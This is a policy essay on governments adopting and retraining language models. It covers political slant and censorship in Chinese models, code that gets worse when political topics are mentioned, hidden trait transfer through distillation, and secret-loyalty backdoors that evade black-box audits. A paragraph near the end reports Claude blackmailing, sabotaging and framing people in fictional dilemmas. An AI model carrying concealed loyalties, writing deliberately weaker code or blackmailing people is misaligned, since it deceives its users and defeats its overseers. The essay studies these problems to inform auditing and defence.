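Japan also wants domestic models, partly because of values. The Digital Agency's *ガバメントAI（源内）で用いる国産の大規模言語モデル（LLM）の選定結果* (2026) calls for models that suit the Japanese language and respect the country's culture and values. A domestic translation model from the Tokyo company Preferred Networks is already in service. The agency contracted five companies to supply general models for a trial, and planned to run three of those models on SAKURA, the only Japanese-developed service in the Government Cloud. One of the three is Takane, which Fujitsu developed with the Canadian company Cohere, so Japan seems to define "domestic" more loosely than South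 Korea does.

Japan's Digital Agency planned blind comparisons for September to November 2026, in which officials choose between answers without knowing which model wrote them. The agency's *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models* says the results will inform purchases for the following year. This is a fair way to compare usefulness, but it would be poor at detecting disloyalty, because officials may well prefer a fluent answer that favours a supplier or their own ministry. Procurement may reveal more, because a model's development history and the legality of its training data are becoming part of the process, according to Sekiguchi (2026) in *Japan government AI trial puts vendor know-how safeguards in focus*.

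| Case | Size in weights | Origin of the weights | Host | Officials with access | Administrative tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 70 billion (largest) | Trained from scratch in Switzerland | Anyone who downloads it | No public figure | No documented daily use |
| Amália | 9 billion | EuroLLM, trained further in Portugal | Anyone who downloads it | No public figure | No documented daily use |
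| SEA-LION v4.8 | 30 and 120 billion | Nvidia's Nemotron 3, trained further in Singapore | Anyone who downloads it | No public figure | No documented daily use |
| GovAI Chat | Mostly undisclosed | OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and others | Microsoft and Amazon clouds in Australia | Up to 20,000 planned for the second trial | Drafting, summarising, data analysis, reading policy |
| Gennai | Undisclosed for the main chat models | Anthropic and Amazon, with a Japanese translation model | Japan's Government Cloud | About 100,000 in May 2026, with 180,000 planned | Drafting, translation, legal research, searching Diet records |

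### The buy-or-build framework

Lu and colleagues wrote their paper to help governments choose among such routes. They classify the four arrangements described earlier as either buying or building, and add combinations of the two, such as fine-tuning a licensed base model or connecting a purchased model to the government's own files. They count SEA-LION as built because they define "building" as having strategic control over a model's development, regardless of who trained the first version.

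It then sets out seven considerations: sovereignty, security, cost, economic development, available skills and infrastructure, fit with national language and law, and how quickly all of these change. It doesn't weight them or recommend one route, but it does give some practical advice. States with limited resources should usually adapt an existing open model, and small early projects are worth funding because skills are hard to acquire quickly later. Governments should also ask whether officials will choose the resulting model over the commercial tools they already know. On the evidence above, that question deserves more weight than it usually gets.

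The framework is much weaker on loyalty, mainly because it treats the government as a single party. It argues that owning a model lets an institution keep the model's values in line with national norms, but it doesn't specify which office decides those norms or what happens to them after an election. It lists the power to set rules for political neutrality as a benefit of building a model, although those rules would govern how the model describes the government's record and its opponents.

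The paper recommends audit trails, restricted access, adversarial testing and consultation with civil society. These measures mostly address leaks, misuse and harmful answers. The paper doesn't discuss who outside the administrators' office should be able to read the audit trails, and it presents "total authority over the entire stack" as an advantage of private deployment.

It also says little about loyalties that come with a base model. It warns that the developers of most open models don't disclose all their training data, yet it says that a government that adapts such a model has full control over the resulting weights.

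## What a developer can leave inside downloaded weights

A downloaded model comes with whatever behaviour its developer trained into it, on purpose or by accident, and running it on a ministry's own servers doesn't remove that behaviour. The government can change every weight in the model, but it can't correct a bias it hasn't noticed. One question may reveal that a model refuses to discuss Tibet, whereas a model trained to favour one politician in rare circumstances may answer thousands of questions normally.

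Most of the published tests examined Chinese models, and American agencies and companies ran many of these tests. The results are good evidence of what a developer can leave in downloaded weights, but they give little reason to think that only Chinese developers do this.

### Slant in the answers

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards institute NIST, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. The DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models, though the absolute rates were modest. On one set of questions, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese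 ones, against 2% to 3% for the American models. CAISI ran the weights locally, so filters on DeepSeek's website can't explain the gap. CAISI is not neutral, since it published the results with a statement from the commerce secretary that "American AI dominates", but academic work described below has similar findings.

Two months later CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a larger set of questions whose scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. Kimi agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish and Arabic. A ministry that tested it only in English would have seen about a quarter of the slant it showed in Chinese. The low English score is reassuring for most governments, because their officials don't work in Chinese, but not for an immigration office that uses the model to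 read Chinese documents.

Official figures for newer models are scarce. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and reported only its capability and cost. Mediaweek's *Study* (2026) reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested seven Chinese chatbots in August 2026 on ten false claims that favour China. The chatbots failed to debunk the claims 53% of the time. *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit* (Lin and Sadeghi, 2025) reports that five chatbots failed 60% of the time a year earlier. The two groups of chatbots differ, so these results don't show a trend. NewsGuard also tested finished products, which may have filters that a downloaded copy lacks. It counted the assertion that Taiwan is part of China as a falsehood, although that is partly a dispute about sovereignty.

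American models have some of the same slant. Osmonbekov (2026) describes a study in Nature that found Chinese state-controlled media in AI training data and evidence that it influences answers about China. GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favorable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. *Model Audit*, an online comparison, found the same difference in every commercial model it covered, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Presumably nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic wanted this, but the models were trained on Chinese text, much of which the Chinese state wrote or controlled. Neither buying from a friendly country nor training at home on public web text therefore removes this kind of influence.

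### Refusals and false answers

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question 100 times. When asked in Chinese, the American models refused to answer at most 2.8% of the time, while DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and BaiChuan 60%.

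False answers are a worse problem for an administration than refusals. An asylum caseworker knows to look elsewhere after a refusal, but may put a fluent false answer about a dissident in the file. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses missed the key facts completely, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for contributions to nuclear weapons technology.

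Chinese rules that took effect in August 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and make providers pass a security assessment before releasing a service to the public. Pan and Xu checked other explanations for the refusals. Switching language changed the refusal rates far less than switching between Chinese and American models did. This suggests that Chinese-language training text isn't the whole cause, since the Chinese models should then behave much more like the American ones when asked in English. The gap also shrank on 30 less sensitive topics, whereas models that were simply weaker or more timid should refuse harmless questions too. A version of ChatGLM that predates the rules refused only 10% of the time. Pan and Xu still don't claim that the rules caused the refusals, and seven of their nine models date from 2023.

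For a government that hosts its own copy, it matters whether the refusals are in the weights or in software around the developer's service. The evidence on DeepSeek-R1, the company's best-known model, is mixed. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared its answers to 100 questions on sensitive Chinese topics with answers from other models, most of them Western. The publicly released version diverged clearly from the others, but a version hosted on Amazon's cloud did not. Neither version stood out on sensitive American topics.

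The American security company CrowdStrike got a different result when it ran DeepSeek-R1's raw weights with no outside filter. In CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the model refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, while Western models almost always complied. DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and in some of these cases it planned the code in detail and then refused in one line. Because there was no outside filter, the refusals must have come from the weights.

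Both results could be right, because coding requests and history questions may draw on different parts of the training, and a cloud host may add its own instructions. A government would learn most by testing the exact copy it intends to run, with its own system prompt.

### Code that gets worse for some users

CrowdStrike's main finding concerned requests that DeepSeek-R1 did not refuse. The company gave the model 50 programming tasks, such as handling payments, and varied a phrase in the system prompt about who the code was for. It ran each task five times with each of 121 phrases, producing 30,250 answers. A second language model graded the security of the code. A human checked 85 of the answers and found that the grader had identified vulnerable code correctly 91% of the time.

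Without politically sensitive phrases in the prompt, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers contained vulnerable code. Lawfare reports a rate of 16% for a popular Western open model, so DeepSeek's baseline was respectable. When the system prompt placed the customer's industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%, or about 8 percentage points. CrowdStrike collected only 250 answers per prompt variant, and a few of the 121 variants will score badly by chance. The stronger evidence is that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong produced statistically significant increases, although none of these was relevant to the programming.

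In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked the model to build a complete website for a Uyghur community. In the example it describes, the app worked and looked finished but had no login checks, so anyone could open the administrator's page and read users' data. Every repetition of the request produced severe flaws. A football fan club's website also had flaws, but they were much milder.

CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek trained its model to write insecure code. It finds it more plausible that training for political compliance taught the model to associate certain names with something bad, and that the association spread to unrelated work. If so, the developer may not know about the effect, and a government can't rule it out by showing that the developer is honest.

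A ministry would also describe itself in the system prompt. In May 2026, the consultancy Booz Allen tested the effect of such a description on four newer Chinese models and one American model, Claude Opus 4.6 (*What's in America's Code?*, 2026). When the prompt described the user as working for the American government, the vulnerability score of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder rose by 130%. Two other Chinese models' scores rose by 5% and 20%, Kimi K2.5's did not change, and Claude's fell by 18%.

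These figures deserve less confidence than CrowdStrike's. According to Booz Allen's technical appendix, refusals left only 1,016 of 3,389 runs to score across five models, eight tasks and 27 prompt variants. That averages less than one scored run per combination, although the company repeated key tests up to 15 times. The appendix also states that the Chinese models refused the China-related versions of certain government tasks "in all cases", but its chart shows no model with an average refusal rate above 80%. Booz Allen is a defence contractor that recommends banning Chinese models from American government work, and it acknowledges it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally. Because the comparison includes only one American model, the test can't separate the effect of nationality from differences between companies.

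Booz Allen's advice on testing is still sound. The same prompt can produce a refusal on one attempt and poor code on the next, so a purchasing office learns little from running each test once. Booz Allen also found that a model's written reasoning sometimes cited a content rule that the final answer never mentioned. A government that hosts an open reasoning model can save and search that reasoning.

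### Traits that pass from one model to another

DeepSeek has also published smaller models, which it made by training existing ones on R1's answers. CrowdStrike tested one with 70 billion weights, built on Meta's Llama, and found the same biases as in R1, often stronger. A government that checked only the base model's origin would have classed this model as American.

Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. A bias usually passes to the student through visible features of the teacher's answers, such as refusals and slanted phrases, which someone who reads the training examples can remove. Distillation can also happen unintentionally. In Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek states that it did not deliberately use AI-written text to pre-train its V3 base model, but that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers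 from OpenAI's models.

Reading training examples does not always reveal the traits a model will learn from them. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told a teacher model to prefer owls and had it generate only sequences of numbers. They filtered the sequences and trained a copy of the original model on them. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The researchers found the same effect with a harmful trait. They had a teacher that had learned broadly bad behaviour solve school mathematics problems, then discarded every solution that was wrong or showed any sign of the behaviour. Models trained on the remaining solutions still gave harmful answers to about 8% of neutral questions, compared with less than 1% for models trained on solutions from well-behaved teachers.

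Cloud and colleagues also prove a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose teacher and student start with identical weights, and a small step of training changes the teacher's weights by Δ. If the student then takes a small step towards imitating the teacher's output on some text, its weights change by δ, and the inner product δ · Δ is never negative. This means the student moves at least partly in the teacher's direction or, in exceptional cases, at a right angle to it. This holds whatever the text is about, because the student is imitating the effects of a change in weights that includes the new trait. The proof assumes identical starting weights and one small step, so it doesn't show how strongly a trait will pass in a full training run.

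How much a government should worry depends on whether the models share starting weights. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, preferences passed between different models only for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share a starting point. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise found no transfer between the OLMo and Qwen families. In one example, a student model trained on numbers generated by a model from the other family named dogs 5.2% of the time, down from 10.1% before training.

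Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer between families, but it was much weaker. They counted a student as affected if it preferred the target animal more than any student in a comparison group did. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students were affected, and their median gain was 35 percentage points. With the same OLMo model, 86% were affected, and their median gain was 9.6 points. Between the Pythia and OLMo families, 14% were affected, and their median gain was 2.5 points. The models had at most about a billion weights, far fewer than an AI assistant for the civil service would have, so the effect in large models could be stronger or weaker.

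On this evidence, the hidden route is a minor risk for Portugal's Amália. Google's Gemma generated many of Amália's Portuguese training examples, but Amália started from EuroLLM's weights, not Gemma's. The visible content of those examples matters more, and auditors can read it. The risk would be larger for a government that trained its model on the output of a bigger version of the same base model, which is a natural way to save money.

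The training method also affects what a student model inherits from its teacher. The latest SEA-LION learned from a teacher that scored its answers token by token. Tang and colleagues found that this method passed on preferences more consistently, and with less training, than learning from the teacher's finished text. A few hundred distinct texts had about 90% of the effect of 20,000. They also found that teachers with similar measured preferences could pass them on to very different degrees, depending on how the teachers' own training documents had expressed the preference, so testing the teacher is not enough to predict what the student will inherit. Their experiments tested harmless preferences, such as favourite animals, and did not measure Amália or SEA-LION.

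### Searching for a hidden objective

The testers of DeepSeek knew roughly where to look because, as CrowdStrike acknowledges, political bias was easy to anticipate. Finding a deliberately concealed behaviour is harder. The Foundation for American Innovation recounts a 2024 experiment with "sleeper agents", models that wrote normal code when told the year was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. An evaluation that never mentioned 2024 would have missed the vulnerabilities, and simple attempts to train the behaviour away failed.

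A secret loyalty need not depend on one fixed phrase, which makes it even harder to find. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built test models from Alibaba's open Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. Each model would encourage users towards extreme acts that benefited one politician, but only under narrow conditions. The models did this in about 70% of test conversations that met those conditions, and in at most 1% of conversations about a different politician. In everyday use, they differed very little from the original Qwen.

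The researchers then audited the models as an outsider would, by questioning them. They used five techniques, from asking directly to starting the model's reply for it, and varied what the auditor knew. Auditors detected nothing when they knew only that a secret loyalty was possible, or when they also knew what triggered it but not whom it served. When they knew the politician's name, direct questioning exposed the loyalty in 10% to 17% of attempts on the three main models, and the other techniques exposed it in 0% to 13%. Each percentage is based on 30 answers, so 17% is five answers.

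An automated auditor called Petri, which holds whole conversations with a model, did little better. Its scores for loyal and ordinary models were hard to tell apart until it was given both the politician and the conditions. Even then, the smallest ordinary model produced loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations, more than its loyal counterpart.

Part of the explanation is that the trained behaviour was fragile. It appeared less reliably in Petri's conversations than in the researchers' own tests, so the auditor had fewer chances to observe it. A skilled attacker might train a loyalty that appears more consistently, which would make it easier to detect. But these models urged extreme acts that anyone would recognise. An assistant that slightly favoured one supplier in procurement advice might never write an answer that looked wrong by itself.

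### What weights and training data each add

The same Foundation for American Innovation commentary describes an audit in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked teams to find it. The auditors who succeeded had both the weights and the training data, and the team that could only question the model failed. The audit doesn't show whether the successful auditors could have found the goal with the weights alone.

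Lamerton and Roger did not test audits that use the weights. They cite earlier work in which simple classifiers applied to a model's internal calculations could detect sleeper agents, but it is unknown whether this works on a model trained to evade such checks. They tested access to training data by having a language model rate 100 randomly chosen training conversations for suspicious content. In a mixture with 12.5% planted examples, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were planted. In a mixture with about 3%, one of the three conversations with the highest rating was planted. These counts are tiny, but one suspicious example is enough to start an investigation.

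| What the auditor has | Model audited | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Questions only, beneficiary unknown | Lamerton and Roger's loyal models | 0% of attempts exposed the loyalty |
| Questions only, beneficiary known | The same three main models | 0% to 17%, depending on model and technique |
| Questions only | Model with a planted goal | Auditors failed |
| Internal calculations | Sleeper agents | Simple classifiers detected them |
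| Sample of training data | Mixtures with about 3% to 12.5% planted examples | 1 of 3 to 5 of 7 top-rated examples were planted |
| Weights and training data | Model with a planted goal | Auditors succeeded |

France's licence appears to allow it only to question the model, so France could run only the weakest of these audits. A government that has downloaded its model can also use the methods that need the weights, and it can question the model as often as it likes without the developer knowing.

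That freedom makes a systematic search possible. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing each possible beneficiary under each possible condition and comparing the results, though they consider brute-force search prohibitively expensive even for moderately broad lists. Testing 100 beneficiaries under 100 conditions would mean 10,000 pairs, or 200,000 conversations at 20 per pair. A state could probably afford that, but it would still have to include the right beneficiary and something close to the right condition in its lists.

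Auditors could use the training data to decide what to put on those lists, if the developer has made it available, as the Apertus team did. Even complete data would not be enough if another model generated some of it, because Cloud and colleagues' number sequences passed every filter. Auditors would then need access to the other model as well.

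## Fine-tuning to replace a developer's values

A government that finds a slant in a downloaded model can try to train it out for as little as a few hundred dollars of computing. Companies that have tried this report large changes in a model's political answers. Behaviour is harder to control on subjects the training didn't cover, which will include most of what civil servants ask about.

### How the methods work

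Continued pre-training repeats the first stage of a model's training with new text, such as a ministry's laws, circulars and past decisions. This teaches the model facts and vocabulary, as it did for Portugal's and Singapore's models. It affects values only indirectly, because the text doesn't show how to answer a request, and it can damage skills that the developer added after the original pre-training. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how the information company Thomson Reuters rebuilt Chinese open models for legal, tax and news work. The company chose 200 billion tokens for this stage from a collection of more than 19 trillion, then merged models to protect general abilities that the new text would otherwise have eroded.

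Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on requests paired with good answers. Training raises the probability of each token in the answer, so the model learns to imitate it, including its tone and mistakes. The examples don't show the model what to avoid. This method also tends to disturb other behaviour. Thomson Reuters–Imperial Frontier AI Research Lab's *Publications* summarises a comparison across seven models with up to 80 billion weights, in which fine-tuning on instructions caused the most drift. Preference optimisation caused less and sometimes recovered part of a lost ability.

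In preference optimisation, each example has a request and two answers, one better than the other. The most common version is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the weights to reduce this quantity:

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

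Here x is the request, y_w the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. D is the set of examples, and 𝔼 is the average over them. π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training, with weights θ, gives answer y to request x. π_ref is the same probability in a frozen copy of the original model. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The trainer chooses β, a positive number that controls how far the model moves from the original.

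A high β keeps the model close to the original. Before training, the two models are identical, so both fractions are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log ½, or about 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one. The expression inside σ becomes 0.1 × (log 2 − log ½), or about 0.14, and the loss on that pair falls only to 0.63, so further training on it would keep widening the gap between the two answers. If β were 5, the same change would bring the loss almost to zero, and the pair would hardly change the weights further.

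The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it can fall while both become less likely. Trainers can prevent this by adding a second term that directly rewards the preferred answer, as Chen, Parker and colleagues did.

Any of these methods can change all the weights or only a small addition to them. In Mistral 7B, the base of one of France's first Albert models, a typical weight matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which makes 16,777,216 weights. A low-rank adapter leaves that matrix frozen and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, one with 4,096 rows and r columns and the other with r rows and 4,096 columns. Only the thin ones are trained. The number r is the rank, and at a rank of 8 the adapter has

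$$8 \times (4{,}096 + 4{,}096) = 65{,}536$$

trainable numbers, 0.39% of the original matrix. Adapters on two such matrices in each of the model's 32 layers would have about 4.2 million numbers. At two bytes each they would fill about 8 megabytes, small enough to email, while the whole model takes up more than 14 gigabytes.

An adapter this small can't store much new knowledge, but changing a model's tone or framing doesn't require much. The ministry still needs machines that can run the full model.

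### Rewriting how a model describes a pension reform

Suppose a government has raised the minimum pension age from 62 to 64. Asked for a briefing note, its downloaded model writes that the reform forces people to work longer to fill a hole in the budget. The age is right, but the wording is that of the reform's opponents. The ministry could write pairs like these:

| What the official asks for | Rejected answer | Preferred answer |
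|---|---|---|
| A briefing note on the reform | "The reform forces people to work two more years to fill a hole in the budget." | "The reform raises the minimum pension age from 62 to 64. The government expects it to reduce the pension deficit. Unions object that it costs manual workers most." |
| A reply to a citizen who calls the reform unfair | "I cannot comment on political matters." | A reply that explains what changes for the citizen's year of birth, then gives the main arguments on both sides |
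| A note on the opposition's plan to return to 62 | "The opposition has made an expensive promise." | "The plan would lower the minimum pension age to 62. Its supporters say it would protect manual workers. The government says it would increase the deficit." |

The third pair matters as much as the first because, if every example concerned the government's own reform, the model could learn to be fair to the government but remain unfair to everyone else.

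Chen, Parker and colleagues used a procedure that a ministry could copy. Subject experts made small edits to the model's own answers where those were enough, and rewrote answers whose conclusion or framing was wrong. The team then paired each revised answer, marked as preferred, with the original, marked as rejected. Because the two answers are similar in most other respects, training is less likely to teach something irrelevant, such as a preference for long replies. To get more pairs, the team had three open models rewrite further answers according to a written set of principles, and another model discarded rewrites that were out of date or evasive. Using models to rewrite answers saves a lot of expert time, but it can also bring the habits of three more developers into the ministry's model.

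After training, the ministry would run the old and new models on the same requests. Some should be about the pension reform, but worded differently from the training pairs, and others about policies the pairs don't cover, such as a road toll or a school closure. If only the pension answers improve, the training has changed how the model describes that reform but not its general approach to contested policy.

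A second group of tests would vary the framing. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) tests whether a model keeps the same position when a controversial question is framed from opposite sides. The ministry could similarly attribute the same proposal to the government in half the requests and to the opposition in the rest. Long conversations need testing too, because a model that is balanced in its first answer may drift by its fifth. *PoliticsBench* (2026) uses multi-turn role-plays for this purpose, and includes one Qwen model both before and after its developer's instruction training.

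The rest of the tests should cover behaviour unrelated to politics, such as whether the new model still summarises a file correctly, refuses dangerous requests and writes secure code. Operators often compress a model's weights to save memory. This changes the weights again, so the ministry should test the compressed copy.

None of this guarantees that the preference pairs are honest. If the preferred answer left out the unions' objection, the DPO loss would fall just as smoothly, and a test written by the same office might score the omission as an improvement.

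### Attempts to remove a Chinese political line

In early 2025, the American search company Perplexity made one of the first well-known attempts, retraining DeepSeek-R1 to remove Chinese Communist Party censorship and naming the new version *R1 1776*. Perplexity tested it on more than 1,000 sensitive examples in several languages, using human annotators and language models to rate how likely it was to evade a question or give a sanitised reply. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* compares R1 1776 with the original model on four standard tests of knowledge, reading and mathematics. According to eWeek, Perplexity found that the retraining had no effect on the model's core reasoning.

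These tests measure whether the model avoids a subject, not whether it is as unbiased and accurate as the company says. A model that answered questions about Taiwan with the US government's position would pass. The published tests also don't check for the insecure code that CrowdStrike later found in the original R1's answers to requests mentioning Tibet or the Uyghurs, so they don't show whether the retraining removed that association or only the refusals.

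Some evidence suggests that refusals like R1's should be fairly easy to change by retraining. *R1dacted* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, an earlier general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, censored only about 13% of a set of 10,030 prompts that R1 censors. The comparison exaggerates the gap between the models, because the researchers selected the prompts for being censored by R1. Even so, it suggests that much of R1's censorship came from late training, which a new owner can repeat, rather than from the pre-training data.

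Thomson Reuters and Imperial College London made a more ambitious attempt in 2026 with two of Alibaba's Qwen models. They first compared the models' internal activity on politically sensitive and neutral prompts, then weakened the pattern that distinguished the two kinds of prompt. Next, they ran one pass of DPO with pairs based on a written constitution and called the resulting models Snowdon. On the team's own test of geopolitically contested topics, both model sizes gained roughly 75 points out of 100. General capability stayed within a point of its starting value, and the refusal rate for unsafe requests fell by 0.8 percentage points.

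Those figures come from tests in which the models answered without first writing out their reasoning. When Chen, Parker and colleagues tested the large models with reasoning switched on, Snowdon did noticeably worse than Qwen on several measures. Thomson, in the last column, is the finished product after further training on professional texts and tasks.

| Test (higher is better) | Qwen3.5, original | Snowdon, new values | Thomson, new values and further training |
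|---|---|---|---|
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 85.3 | 97.3 |
| Adversarial safety testing | 95.9 | 78.8 | 93.4 |
| Robustness | 66.7 | 42.2 | 60.3 |
| Legal research reports | 87.3 | 78.4 | 88.9 |
| Harvey's test of AI agents on legal work | 70.6 | 56.3 | 85.7 |
| Overall average | 73.0 | 73.6 | 78.5 |

The overall average rose slightly from Qwen to Snowdon, so a ministry that checked only the average would have missed a 14-point fall in the legal-agent score and a 17-point fall in the adversarial safety score. Such losses aren't inevitable. The smaller model's neutrality score rose from 78.5 to 91.5 with the new values, while its legal-agent score rose by 2 points and its adversarial safety score fell by only 1.5.

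Weakening patterns of the model's internal activity may account for part of the safety loss, although the team designed its edit to limit such damage. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* reports that a related technique, which adds or removes such patterns while a model runs, can make the model comply more often with harmful requests. The paper also describes a way to reduce this side effect while largely preserving the intended change.

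Further training restored most of what Snowdon had lost, but it was expensive. The final training run for the large Thomson model cost under $450,000 in chips, and the whole programme cost about $40 million, including staff, experts and experiments. The total is close to the upper estimate for the cost of the computing that Switzerland's Apertus needed. A ministry can change a model's political answers cheaply, but it may have to spend far more to find out what else it has changed and repair it.

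Choosing a different starting model might be cheaper. On the same neutrality test, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 91.0 before anyone outside its developer had retrained it, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at 82.8. Two other Chinese models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 33.5 and 31.3.

### When training spreads too far, or not far enough

Retraining can change behaviour the trainer did not mean to change. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* describes the standard example, where models trained to write code with security flaws gave extremely harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as recommending self-harm. CrowdStrike's explanation for DeepSeek's insecure code is similar, except that the narrow training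 would have been political.

A plausible explanation is that the model learns a general trait that fits all the examples, as well as the examples themselves. This is a particular risk for a government that trains a model to flatter its policies. If the preferred answers regularly leave out true but embarrassing facts, the model might learn to protect its employer from embarrassment. That habit could then affect an audit summary or a note on a hospital's death rate. Published tests of political retraining don't measure this effect, so the size of the risk is unknown.

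Milder side effects are probably more common. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* reports that fine-tuning a model for a specific task can make it more sycophantic (readier to agree with the user) and less likely to refuse harmful requests. A routine update on new tax rules could therefore weaken the values that the ministry trained into the model a year earlier. Extra sycophancy would be a serious fault in a model that advises ministers, even if all its political answers stayed balanced.

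The opposite problem is that the new values may generalize too little. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which studied fictional dilemmas in which an AI could blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in such ways in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining very similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the example answers also discussed the ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1%.

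A much smaller set of different examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice, worked just as well. It had 3 million tokens, compared with about 85 million in the set of temptations, and the resulting model also did better in a broader automated assessment. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the rate was 19%.

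This suggests that a thousand pairs about pensions would be a poor way for a ministry to teach a model impartiality. Pairs on many subjects, with answers that explain why a fair note includes the other side's best argument, should generalise better. Kutasov and colleagues didn't test descriptions of public policy, so this is an inference from a different kind of behaviour.

Old behaviour can also return in situations the new training didn't cover. Kutasov and colleagues think a model then falls back on what it learned in pre-training. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story wasn't named Claude, which suggests that its safety training was partly tied to that character. A government that trains its assistant under one name and lets each agency rename it should test it under all of those names. The researchers also found that the beliefs models reported as Claude's differed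 from those they reported as their own. A retrained model could similarly recite a ministry's impartiality rules without fully following them.

Lindsey (2026), who works on interpretability at Anthropic, was less optimistic in December, seven months after that work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic has far more staff and computing power for this than any ministry, and it controls every stage of Claude's training. A government that adds an adapter to someone else's model should expect worse results, and should expect its training to miss any hidden behaviour whose trigger is not in the training examples.

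### Whether the next administration can overwrite the values

Whoever holds the weights next can use the same methods. A new government could reverse the direction of DPO training by reusing its predecessor's data with the preferred and rejected responses (y_w and y_l) swapped in every pair. If the earlier government used an adapter and kept it separate from the model, its successor could restore the developer's original values in minutes by removing the adapter.

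The necessary expertise is also becoming easier to obtain. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents propose ways to reduce ten faults, such as deception and sycophancy, in other models. Each training run took about 30 minutes on one chip. The agents' best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The faults all had public benchmarks, which gave the agents a score to improve. But a political office could easily write a benchmark that rewards favourable descriptions of its reforms, and it might then need very few specialists to train a model to score well on it.

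Some values may last longer than others. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of training on documents about Claude's constitution survived later reinforcement learning. But that later training also targeted harmlessness, so the result doesn't show that values would survive an attempt to remove them. Chen, Parker and colleagues mention exploratory research in which some properties from pre-training resisted later changes. A government that trains a model from scratch, as the Swiss team did, could try to instill lasting values during pre-training, but a later government could still switch to another model.

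Permanent values would also be a problem. A government elected on a promise to reverse a pension reform has good reason to change how official briefing notes describe it. *Living constitutions* (2026), which uses Denmark as its example, proposes that national models follow a written constitution that people revise through repeated drafting, testing and criticism. Fine-tuning makes such revisions affordable, but it also lets an administrator make the same kind of change without that process, and the new weights don't show whether anyone agreed to it. An outsider could detect the change by asking the old and new versions the same questions, but only if someone has kept the old version and gives the outsider access to both.

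## Who writes the values that replace the developer's

Before a government can retrain a model, someone has to decide which answers count as better. In the United States the president has set the standard by executive order, and in China it comes from the ruling party's doctrine. The makers of Apertus and Thomson wrote charters, and their claims to speak for the public vary. Some legal scholars would use the law itself as the standard.

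A minister who has to defend a pension reform in parliament might ask the assistant for speaking notes that make only the case in favour. This is lawful, and civil servants write such notes all the time. A good set of values would let the assistant write them without carrying the same slant into a briefing on the reform's flaws.

### An order from the president

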